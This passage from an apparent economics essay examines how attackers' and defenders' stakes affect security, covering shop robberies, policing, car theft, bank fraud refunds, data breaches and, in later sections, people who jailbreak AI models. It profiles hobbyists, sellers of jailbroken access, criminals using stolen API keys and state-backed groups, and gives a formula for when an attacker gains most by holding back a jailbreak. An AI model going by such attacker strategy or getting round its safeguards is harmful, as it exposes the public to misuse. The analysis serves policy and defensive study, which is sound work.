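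Shops can also improve their defences without changing anyone's stake. A second clerk, for example, adds a witness even if neither clerk has anything more to lose from a robbery. In a list of 14 studies of convenience store robberies, ten supported having at least two clerks on duty and two supported having a security guard. Not every study looked at both measures, so these counts are not a fair comparison of the two.

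There is better data on how much police officers can vary their effort. Police unions in New Jersey could not strike, so an arbitrator settled many of their pay disputes by choosing either the union's offer or the city's. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) covers 383 of these disputes and compares what happened after the union won with what happened after it lost. The two offers differed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, and crime and arrest records before the decision were similar whichever side won.

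Over the following year, police who had won solved about 12% more crimes by arrest than police who had lost. The gap was larger when the losing union had asked for much more than it got. Mas reports that officers did not appear to change how they enforced the law on murder and rape. But these crimes were so rare in the data that a 12% effect could easily have gone unnoticed, so officers may not have kept up their effort where the harm was greatest.

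The rulings changed the officers' pay and probably their sense of fair treatment. They did not change what an officer lost if a burglar escaped, and nothing suggests that they brought new equipment, information or supervision. Mas's study therefore provides little evidence on whether guardians work harder when they have more at stake in each case. It does show that employees can noticeably reduce their effort over a grievance, which is easier when they bear little of the resulting loss.

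Arrests are an imperfect measure of that effort. In Nagin's view, police deter crime mainly by being present, and an officer whose presence prevents a robbery makes no arrest. In a randomised experiment he describes, doubling patrols at high-crime places cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Fewer arrests could in principle mean better deterrence, as in Buechel and Muehlheusser's model of inspectors. This probably wasn't the case in New Jersey, because recorded crime rose by about 5.5% in the cities where police had lost. However, the difference in crime between those cities and the ones where police had won was well within the range of chance.

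### Car makers and car owners

A car manufacturer loses little when a thief steals a car it has already sold. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) makes this point about stolen goods in general, using British burglaries in 2003–04. The average burglary cost the victim £846 in stolen property and the criminal justice system £1,137, and the companies that made the goods paid neither amount.

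In 1992 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, tried to give car makers more to lose by publishing how often thieves stole each type of car. The first Car Theft Index appeared in *Car Theft in England and Wales* (Houghton, 1992). Car security was poor at the time. In interviews that year, 20% of car thieves in Greater Manchester claimed they could get into a car and drive it away within 30 seconds. If buyers avoided the cars at the top of the index, their makers would lose sales. In most of the earlier cases, better information was a rival explanation for better defence, but here it was used to raise the organisational stake, because buyers can't otherwise see how easy a car is to steal.

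Manufacturers improved car security, most importantly with the electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. In an industry survey, immobilisers were standard on 95% of new British-made models by 1996. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office study (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), estimates that they account for at least a quarter, and possibly half, of the fall in car theft in England and Wales.

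It is much harder to say how much of this was due to the index. Immobilisers reached the Dutch and Swedish markets in the same years as the British one, and the Australian market slightly earlier. In 1995 the European Union also passed a rule requiring immobilisers on all new cars from October 1998. Small cars, which made up most of the cars on the road, did not commonly have them until about 1997, so the approaching law probably mattered more than bad publicity for the cheapest models.

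The law raised manufacturers' stake much further, because they could not sell a new car without an immobiliser. Morgan and colleagues compare seven countries, including the United States, which never passed such a law. Half of American vehicles had immobilisers by about 2006, six years later than in the European countries and Australia. In the five years after half of a country's vehicles had immobilisers, car thefts fell by 34% to 46% in all seven countries, although the earlier trends had ranged from a fall of 33% to a rise of 9%.

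The same history shows that crime totals can be a poor measure of defensive effort. About 11% of attempts to steal a car or something inside it failed in 1981, compared with about 40% by the early 1990s, which suggests that security had improved a good deal. Yet thefts rose sharply in those years because other pressures towards crime were stronger. Thefts began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had an electronic immobiliser, and at first they fell for unprotected cars too. Judging car makers by the number of stolen cars would have meant blaming them while security was improving and then giving them too much credit when thefts fell.

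Owners can also protect their cars, but other people may get most of the benefit, as with Lojack, the hidden tracking device mentioned earlier. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the research organisation NBER, reports that three units in a central city prevent about one car theft a year. The arrest rate for thefts of cars with Lojack is three times as high as for other cars. The device therefore makes capture more certain, which is the kind of deterrence Nagin finds most effective.

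Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimate that in high-crime areas, one more Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, brought society as much as 15 times what it cost. Owners who bought one got less than 10% of the total benefit. An owner who gets 5% of a benefit worth 15 times the cost gets back only three-quarters of what he paid, so he won't buy it. Theft insurance reduces his stake further.

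This is more direct evidence of underinvestment than the trials with landlords, because it compares the benefit of extra protection with its cost. Like Anderson and Moore's point about guards, it does not depend on how much the thief stands to lose.

In a later study of Lojack, Gonzalez Navarro argues that other car owners gain only if thieves don't know which cars carry the device. Insurers can encourage owners to buy it by offering discounts, but Ayres and Levitt found that the existing discounts were well below the level that would be best for society.

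## Fraud and data breaches: what happens when losses move to the party that can prevent them

Car makers improved their security under pressure from publicity and the law, but nobody made them pay for stolen cars. Regulators have gone further with banks, sometimes making them refund fraud victims so that the bank bears the loss instead of the customer. Banks have usually improved their defences as a result, and the type of fraud covered by the rules has usually fallen. It is often unclear how much of the fall is due to the refunds, and some fraud seems to have moved to payments that nobody has to refund. These rules don't change the fraudster's penalty for failure, so they test the effect of the defending organisation's stake but not the attacker's.

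### Cash machines

Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) compares American and British banks, which in the early 1990s ran similar cash machines under very different rules for disputed withdrawals. A US court had believed a customer who denied making a withdrawal rather than the bank's experts, who said she must have made it. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had taken the money.

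Anderson thought the British policy weakened security in two ways. Staff could steal with little fear of being caught, because the bank would blame the customer. He estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that handed out cards and PINs through its branches might expect about two such thefts every business day. Most would be withdrawals near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless. The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not see patterns in the fraud. An American bank that paid a refund had a record of the loss as well as a reason to prevent the next one. The difference between the countries may therefore owe as much to what the banks knew about fraud as to who bore the losses.

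British banks do not seem to have saved money on security. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, writes that US banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. In the contest models, by contrast, a defender with less to lose spends less. Perhaps a bank that doesn't count its fraud losses can't tell which of its defences work. In the passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson and Moore say the cause "may have been" moral hazard among the staff, who became "lazy and careless".

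There is little evidence for the comparison, which Anderson makes without giving fraud totals for either country. He later added Norway and the Netherlands, where customers also had to prove the bank wrong, but the four countries differ in many ways besides this rule. American banks were not all careful, either. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, and by late 1990 only 300 of these processing centres had bought the secure hardware that the card networks expected them to use. Anderson also had a side in the dispute. He recalls in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015) that he was an expert witness when 2,000 people sued 13 British banks for £2 million.

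There is better evidence that British banks did not know how well their machines worked. In June 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two in three million transactions. During the lawsuit, the figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000 and then one in 34,000, about 44 times the minister's figure. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. British fraud records from this period would be unreliable for the same reason, but they would probably understate the problem, so better records might well have strengthened Anderson's case.

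### Frauds that banks pay for and frauds they don't

Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* compares types of fraud within the United States, using losses reported to the FBI. It separates frauds for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as those using stolen card details, from frauds for which the victim usually pays, such as fake investments.

| Who usually pays | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
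|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and other intermediaries | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Victims | $6.7 billion | $9.9 billion | $11.5 billion |

According to Moore, banks work hard to stop the frauds they pay for, so criminals turn to the others. He had just experienced one that banks don't pay for. In April 2024 he paid $789.99 to a scammer through PayPal and disputed the payment the next evening. PayPal closed the case after 18 minutes because he had authorised the payment himself, and suggested that he contact the seller. The payment took more than another day to clear, so he might have saved the money if PayPal had told him to call his bank at once.

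The FBI figures probably exaggerate the effect of liability. Someone whose bank has refunded a stolen card payment has little reason to report it to the FBI, unlike someone who has lost his savings. The frauds also differ. Fake investments and fraudulent payment requests to businesses accounted for about two-thirds of the losses that victims bore in 2023. Both persuade people to send large sums willingly, which is harder for a bank to recognise than the use of a stolen card. Reported losses from phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or card details, fell from $160 million to $19 million in a single year, although the number of reports fell by only 7% and Moore mentions no change in liability that would explain the drop.

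Moore is more convincing when he argues that banks can often prevent fraud at the lowest cost. A company may never have seen a fake invoice scam before it becomes a target, whereas its bank has dealt with many and can see unusual payments. He accepts that this is not always true. A money-transfer business, for example, often can't tell what a payment is for.

### Chip cards in American shops

Studying a rule change within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing countries or types of fraud. In October 2015 the main American card networks changed who pays when a criminal uses a counterfeit card in a shop. The issuing bank had usually borne the loss. Under the new rule, the shop bore it if the genuine card had a chip and the shop had no terminal that could read it.

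The Federal Reserve's payments study found that in-person card fraud fell between 2015 and 2016, while remote card fraud, much of it online, rose. This is consistent with criminals switching to remote fraud, since a chip doesn't protect a purchase when the customer types in the card number. But online shopping was growing, which would also have increased remote fraud.

The new rule gave shops a reason to buy terminals, but its effect on fraud is hard to separate from that of the technology. Chips are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, so fraud would have fallen in any shop that installed a terminal, whatever its reason. Making one party liable can also leave some losses with parties that can't prevent them. A bank saves money immediately by supplying shops with cheap terminals that criminals can tamper with, but many of the cards the criminals copy belong to other banks' customers.

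### Refunds for bank transfers in Britain

The best data come from a British rule on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending him money, for example by posing as a seller. Banks already had to refund payments that a customer had not authorised, but only a voluntary code, introduced in 2019, covered authorised payments. In 2023 the firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses, and other firms refunded 17%.

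Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund individuals, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can refuse to refund customers who did not take enough care and can deduct up to £100 from most claims. The rule does not cover international payments or transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Here is roughly how the rule changed what each firm could expect to pay for a £100 loss that qualifies for a full refund, using the average refund rates from 2023 for the position before it:

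| | Sending firm, before | Sending firm, after | Receiving firm, before | Receiving firm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the voluntary code | £68 | £50 | About £0 | £50 |
| Had not signed | £17 | £50 | About £0 | £50 |

So firms that had signed the code may have had slightly less at stake in the payments their own customers sent. The change was largest for firms whose accounts received stolen money, because hardly any of them had paid for the losses before.

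Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compares the last nine months of 2023, before firms began preparing for the rule, with the rule's first year in force. The value of these scams was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent, so lower payment activity can't explain the change. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of scams involving small sums.

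Every firm came under the rule on the same day, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison and relies on differences between firms. The five that had received the most stolen money, relative to their payments, reduced that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%, and some did not reduce it at all. We would expect this if firms responded to what they stood to lose. But a firm with an unusually bad record in one period often improves in the next anyway, and Frontier notes that some of the firms outside the code were catching up from weak controls. The falls at the worst firms were so large that the rule probably contributed, though the data can't show how much.

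In interviews, one firm outside the code said that the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It introduced machine-learning models, held back risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast, even though its payments grew quickly. A firm that had signed the code said the rule sped up some improvements but had not "fundamentally led us down a different path". Other firms set up specialist teams to talk to customers who still believed the criminal scamming them. These accounts match the changes in the table, though firms may have found it convenient to tell the regulator's evaluators that the rule worked.

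Bad publicity had much less effect. From October 2023 the regulator published figures on how much fraud the largest banking groups had and how much they refunded. In interviews, most firms discussed the figures only when prompted, and they used them mainly to compare themselves with rivals. Frontier found no clear sign that customers left banks that had poor results. Like the letters to landlords in San Diego, the figures made firms aware of a problem without making them expect to lose much money from it.

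### Whether the extra defence was worth its cost

The British data also allow a rough test of underinvestment. Frontier estimates that the rule cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, not counting refunds. If the rule caused the whole £73 million fall in fraud, society gained £17 million to £29 million a year, which would mean firms had been underinvesting before the rule.

Fraud that moved elsewhere could cancel most of this gain. Losses from international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Losses from scams that sent money to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, before firms started preparing for the rule. Most of the firms and other organisations Frontier interviewed thought criminals were changing their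 methods. Some firms said they had taken resources away from preventing other frauds, while others said their new controls also helped against those.

If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, and if scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier still considers a gain likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The calculation also leaves out victims' distress, which a refund doesn't remove.

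Refunds may also create moral hazard among customers, though Frontier found no evidence of this. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, and 0.5% because the claim was false, though some firms suspected more false claims than they could prove. However, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most could not have become less careful because of it. American customers had a similar right in Anderson's time, and he reports that false claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year.

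### Newer figures

Recorded fraud has since risen. PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* reports the increase for 2025. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised fraud came to £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, and that the number of cases rose by 25%. Unauthorised fraud fell by 2%. These figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, and include international payments and larger companies.

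UK Finance's figures conflict with Frontier's partly because UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so some of the claims that firms closed in 2025 and even 2026 concern payments made before the rule. This explains the number of cases in 2026 less well, because about 69% of them were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, and victims usually notice that quickly. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) also reports that refunds under the rule reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began. The initial fall may therefore have been partly temporary, or criminals may have learned to get past the new controls with smaller scams.

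Both sides of the policy debate go further than this evidence allows. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the regulator's policy, whereas Frontier attributes it "at least partially" to the refunds. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* accepts that refunds help victims but not that they stop fraud, and calls for tougher duties on social media companies. The banks would obviously like others to share the cost of refunds, but they have a point about who can prevent the harm. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases and a third of losses began on online platforms, which do not have to contribute to the refunds. A platform that removed a fake advertisement would save money for the banks and their customers but might lose the advertising revenue.

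### Data breaches

When criminals steal customer records, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in how the firm protected the data. California began requiring firms to tell people about such breaches in 2003, and the other states followed. A firm that has to announce a breach may lose customers or face lawsuits, so these laws give it a greater stake in preventing breaches without setting a fine for poor security.

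Data breach disclosure laws have had a small measured effect. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared identity theft across states from 2002 to 2009 as they adopted the laws, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. The estimate doesn't show that firms improved their security, because people who learn of a breach can also protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card. Notices may also lead more victims to report the crime, in which case the true reduction would be larger.

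The effect may be small partly because most breaches cost firms little. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, Romanosky (2016) studied about 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the firm less than $200,000, or 0.4% of its annual revenue, which was about what it spent on computer security in a year. If even perfect security would save a firm so little, it has no financial reason to spend much more, however much its customers would lose. Customers' losses are hard to compare with the firm's, because victims of identity theft rarely know which breach exposed their details.

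The typical cost of a breach is a poor guide to the worst cases. After criminals took data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the company agreed to a settlement of up to $700 million. That is a large sum for one firm, but less than $5 per person affected. A rare loss of this size can add more to a firm's expected costs than many small ones, so typical figures may understate how much the firm has at stake.

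Kamiya and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, found that when attackers took customers' financial information, shareholders' losses, measured by share prices, were much larger than the firm's out-of-pocket costs. Sales growth also slowed at large firms and retailers. Boards paid more attention to risk management afterwards, which is consistent with the idea that firms respond after suffering a loss. But more attention from the board doesn't necessarily improve security, and boards may also have been responding to weaknesses they discovered because of the breach.

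### Paying for protection against claims

Larger damages for a breach or a fraud would give a firm more reason to improve its security, but also more reason to make itself harder to sue. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* how lawyers often take charge after a breach and discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, since customers might use a written report in court. This protects the firm from liability but makes it harder for its security staff to learn from the attack.

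British payment firms had similar options under the refund rule. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, while others never used this exception. Firms outside the old code made the deduction of up to £100 in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for firms that had signed it. But Frontier estimates that at least 70% of firms' additional spending, or £31 million to £42 million a year, went on detecting and preventing fraud. The rest went on handling claims, disputes, reporting and compliance. The rule probably encouraged prevention by leaving firms few grounds for refusing a claim, so preventing the fraud was the main way to avoid paying for it.

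## What failure costs people who jailbreak AI models

Most people who jailbreak AI models lose little when they fail, because a refused request takes only a few seconds and they can try again. Courts have sent some people to prison, but for what they did with a model after getting past its safeguards. The argument from asymmetric stakes assumes that attackers lose more by failing than defenders do, which is true of only a few jailbreakers, mainly those with an operation to hide or a valuable method to lose.

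Five kinds of people do this, and their gains and risks differ a good deal:

| | What success brings | What a failed attempt costs | What getting caught costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Fun, information, attention | Seconds or minutes | An account or a forum |
| Paid testers | Pay, reputation | Time, perhaps a bonus | Nothing, if they have permission |
| Sellers of access | Income from customers | Sales, until they find another method | Lawsuits, sometimes prison |
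| Ordinary criminals | Proceeds of theft, fraud or extortion | Time | An account, often someone else's, and prosecution for the main crime |
| State-backed groups | Intelligence or influence | Time | Exposure of the operation |

### Hobbyists and paid testers

Trying to get past a refusal is common. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week in summer 2024. About a quarter had tried to make it produce something it had refused. About 36% of UK adults used chatbots that often, so roughly one adult in eleven had tried this. Entertainment, curiosity about the limits and wanting specific information were about equally common reasons. Some of these people were hardly attackers, such as one who was writing a book with a gory scene and another who thought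 the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

Enthusiasts put in more work. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active in online discussions of jailbreaking. Most jailbroke models in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it, and many also worried about the harm the models could do. Success could bring an audience, and one person's post reached about 100,000 people. It could also lead to work, and one interviewee said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

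Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Failure could even be fun. One man who wanted a fight between two fictional characters got a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged, and he liked it better. Only one person recalled being criticized for publishing jailbreaks, and only once. People planning a crime would probably not have agreed to an interview, and Inie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was likely to tell them about illegal activity.

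These hobbyists worked for hours with almost nothing to lose, which fits badly with the idea that fear of failure drives attackers. In the contest model, enjoyment has the same effect as making effort less burdensome, and it is easy to mistake this for a large stake.

Paid testers have a salary or a fee at stake, and sometimes a bounty, but a tester who finds nothing has still done the job. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that researchers who study such testing took it up for reasons that included competitions, checking models against European law and wanting to fix the weaknesses they found. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that testers made 198,000 attempts on a defence built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, without finding a universal jailbreak. They could keep trying after each failure, and over about 1,700 hours they made an attempt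 every 31 seconds on average.

American law probably treats these testers more leniently than hobbyists. According to *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), a note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, federal prosecutors should not bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. Someone who jailbreaks a model for fun may not qualify. The law is also unsettled on whether a jailbreak counts as hacking at all. A legal scholar writing for Lawfare argues that manipulating an AI model can break the main federal hacking law, but accepts that some manipulation may be protected speech or legitimate research.

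### Sellers of access

People who sell ways around a model's safeguards lose sales when the model's maker blocks their method, until they find another. They therefore have more at stake in each jailbreak than hobbyists do.

Some sellers of jailbroken access don't seem to fear getting caught. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot for criminals that was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's model Grok in August 2026. The service appeared in Google's search results, published prices for five subscription levels and took payment in cryptocurrency.

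People who jailbreak AI models risk being sued. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group's members resold altered access to its AI services with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and other harmful material. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) lists the four developers Microsoft later named, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft also accused the group of breaking into customers' accounts, so the jailbreak was only part of the complaint. Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the suit a positive move but was "not sure this will matter in the end". An American judgment would be hard to enforce in some of these places, and the defendants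 may have minded losing their anonymity more than a judgment.

Six people in the Chinese province of Zhejiang faced far more serious consequences. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how a former AI programmer at a large games company set up a team to build a sexual chatbot. They got past a model's limits on sexual content and charged users for chats and pictures. The service opened in January 2025. Police began investigating in July and had arrested all six by the end of September. The court in Yuyao fined them and sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. None of them appealed.

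The service had taken in $24,000. An equal split would give each person $4,000 before costs, less than the burglar in the earlier example expected from a single job.

Their offence was producing obscene material for profit. The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that the team had built the system and deliberately broken the model's limits, so the team controlled the output and counted as its producer. The jailbreak helped establish who was guilty, though it was not itself the crime. China News Service's *大厂程序员利用AI模型制作淫秽物品牟利 被处有期徒刑* (2026) adds that China's highest court confirmed in September that people who use AI to make, sell or spread obscene material can be prosecuted.

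If the team had never got past the model's limits, there would have been no pictures, no customers and presumably no trial. A penalty for success has the opposite effect on effort from a penalty for failure. An attacker who risks punishment only if he succeeds has a stake equal to his gain minus the expected punishment. Suppose each member of the team expected to make $4,000, put the chance of prison at 5% and would have paid $50,000 to avoid it. The expected punishment is $2,500, so his stake is only $1,500. A harsher sentence would shrink his stake further, and he would put less work into the jailbreak or give up, though he might put more work into hiding.

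### Criminals and state-backed groups

Ordinary criminals use the model as a tool for some other crime, and the gains can be large. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking criminal stole data from a business and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. He later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. He was trying to steal access, not jailbreak a model, but his attempts show how little an attacker can lose by failing if he can move on to the next attempt.

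The usual penalty for jailbreaking a model is a closed account. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But many criminals use other people's accounts by stealing API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the owner's expense. According to Anthropic, a stolen key can be resold, provides free computing, and makes the thief's activity look like the owner's. One political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. When a company closes an account used this way, the customer whose key was stolen bears the loss first.

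Police can still find people who use AI to commit crimes, but the charges are for the crimes themselves. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that a teenager in Japan faces charges of obstructing business after allegedly using ChatGPT to write the software for an attack on a film company's services. IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) describes a woman charged with making threats after Anthropic reported her chat to the police as a threat of a mass shooting. Her case shows that chatbot users are less anonymous than they may think, but it is weak evidence about the risks of jailbreaking, since she would have risked the same charge for sending the threat by email.

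State-backed groups want intelligence or influence, and they seem to treat refusals as minor setbacks. Anthropic describes a Russian operation that was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator settled for a different version of the story.

Discovery is more serious for these groups because it can also expose their earlier operations. AI companies can see an operation while its members are still planning it, whereas a social media site usually sees only what they publish. In the Central African case, Anthropic closed the account after a tip from outside researchers and publicly linked the operation to an organisation that it believes Russian foreign intelligence controls. In another case, it traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one account and a French advertising agency. It also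 identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates in Hunan province, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

Some groups try to avoid this by using foreign phone numbers, changing accounts often and routing their traffic through services that hide their location. These precautions support the premise that people work harder when they have more to lose, although these groups put the extra work into concealment rather than the jailbreak. Exposure also does attackers less harm than it used to. One Russian espionage group had AI agents that checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt the malware if so.

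The people who do this work may have little to lose themselves. The Central African operation employed writers under contract and planned to dismiss them after three strikes, so they risked losing a job, which is closer to what a guard risks than what a burglar does. The distinction between personal and organisational stakes therefore applies to attackers too, and a government may care far more about the result than its employees do.

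OpenAI reports much the same penalty. It banned users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies, including one who wanted a proposal for a tool to track the travel of people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related". *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a ban on a group of accounts behind a propaganda campaign. In both cases, OpenAI banned the users for what they were doing with ChatGPT.

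The companies' reports are a skewed sample because they cover only people the companies caught, and Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases. Many cases also involve requests that a model answered without being jailbroken, so the reports are better evidence about the consequences of misusing a model than about the consequences of failing to jailbreak one.

### Rules against jailbreaking itself

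Penalties for jailbreaking alone are mild. PiunikaWeb reports that Reddit closed the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users, for breaking a rule against interfering with the site. The social network X changed its terms, effective 15 January 2026, to forbid jailbreaking, and users who break them can lose their accounts.

Losing a forum hurts hobbyists, who learn most of what they know from each other, but they can easily replace it. Many of the Reddit users moved to the chat platform Discord, where much of this activity already took place. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of jailbreaks collected from online communities, found that 42.9% of them had appeared on Discord first. The ban may have made jailbreaks harder for AI companies to find, if some of the new groups are private.

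### The same odds for a burglar

The jailbreaks that *PrompTrend* collected from Discord worked in only 2.8% of tests. At that rate, someone who made a hundred attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success by the retry formula, or less if the attempts were near copies of each other.

Suppose the burglar from the earlier example, with $5,000 to gain and a one in fifty chance of prison if he fails, had the same 2.8% chance of success. His expected gain per attempt would be $140 and his expected penalty about $970, so he would not try. A hobbyist who would pay $20 for an answer gains an average of 56 cents per attempt, which is enough to keep him trying if he values the time and trouble lost to a refusal at less than that.

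Companies could give attackers more to lose by closing accounts after refusals. If the hobbyist values his account about as much as the answer, he will stop only when the chance of a ban per refusal exceeds roughly 2.8%, or one in 35. Bans would stop some attackers but would hardly affect a criminal using a stolen key, and they would also catch novelists and people whose harmless requests the chatbot misread. A company could harm fewer ordinary users by banning people only for requests in the most dangerous domains, where there are fewer innocent explanations.

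A burglar alarm usually goes off when a burglary is going wrong, but a company that monitors accounts can also catch and ban a user whose jailbreak worked. If it is equally likely to catch successful and failed jailbreaks, bans deter attempts without making anyone try harder.

### Methods worth saving

The comparison with a burglar works better for someone who has a strong jailbreak that few others know about. Each use gives the company a chance to discover it and block it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of when such an attacker should use it. The jailbreak's chance of still working halves every *h* months. Meanwhile models become more capable, and each time their capability doubles, which takes *τ* months, misuse gains as much value again as it has today. After a wait of *t* months, the jailbreak's expected value, as a multiple of its value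 today, is

(1 + *t*/*τ*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is highest at *t* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or at *t* = 0 if that is negative. With capability doubling every 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working, but its expected value is 1.9 times what it was at the start. If the half-life is three months or less, waiting has no benefit.

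Attackers may hold jailbreaks back, in which case observed attacks would understate what capable attackers can do. This is most plausible for well-funded groups that can afford to wait, since a seller needs something to sell this month and a hobbyist who wants attention gets none for a secret jailbreak. The model also depends on companies blocking the jailbreaks they find. Some are slow to do so, which lengthens a jailbreak's half-life but also makes it safer to use now.

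The available records don't show how common this is. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, among the cases in its report. This could mean that the models' safeguards worked, that attackers were saving their methods for something better, or that Anthropic missed some misuse.

Even these attackers can lose a jailbreak whether it succeeds or fails, because the company may study either attempt, so the loss is not quite a penalty for failure. If successful and failed attempts are equally likely to reveal the jailbreak, the attacker has a reason to use it rarely and choose his targets well, but no extra reason to make a given attempt succeed. His position is more like the burglar's if failed attempts are more likely to attract attention, for example because the company reviews refused requests first.

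## What a jailbreak costs AI companies, and whether their safeguards follow the cost

A jailbreak usually costs an AI company very little. The main exception came in June 2026, when a US government order over one reported jailbreak led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for nearly three weeks. The strength of a company's safeguards doesn't seem to depend much on what it stands to lose. Researchers tested four leading models the following month, all from companies that faced much the same laws. Two models resisted every attack, and the other two were jailbroken at an average cost of less than $300 per jailbreak. The companies' priorities explain more of this difference.

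### What a company can lose

Customers rarely know when a stranger jailbreaks the model they use, but they notice at once when it refuses their own harmless requests. A company that fears losing them therefore has a reason to loosen its safeguards, at least until a jailbreak leads to a well-known disaster. Monitoring can also put customers off. Anthropic keeps data from customers of its model Fable 5 for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls this "a policy change that carries real costs for us with customers".

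Victims can sue AI companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) cites a Florida lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT aid mass shooters. A lawsuit over a jailbreak would probably be harder to win, because the company could blame the user who deliberately got past its safeguards.

The table compares the main legal penalties for a company with $50 billion of annual revenue, roughly the size of the leading specialist AI developers in 2026.

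| | Largest penalty | Cost to this company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About ten minutes' revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $1.5 billion |
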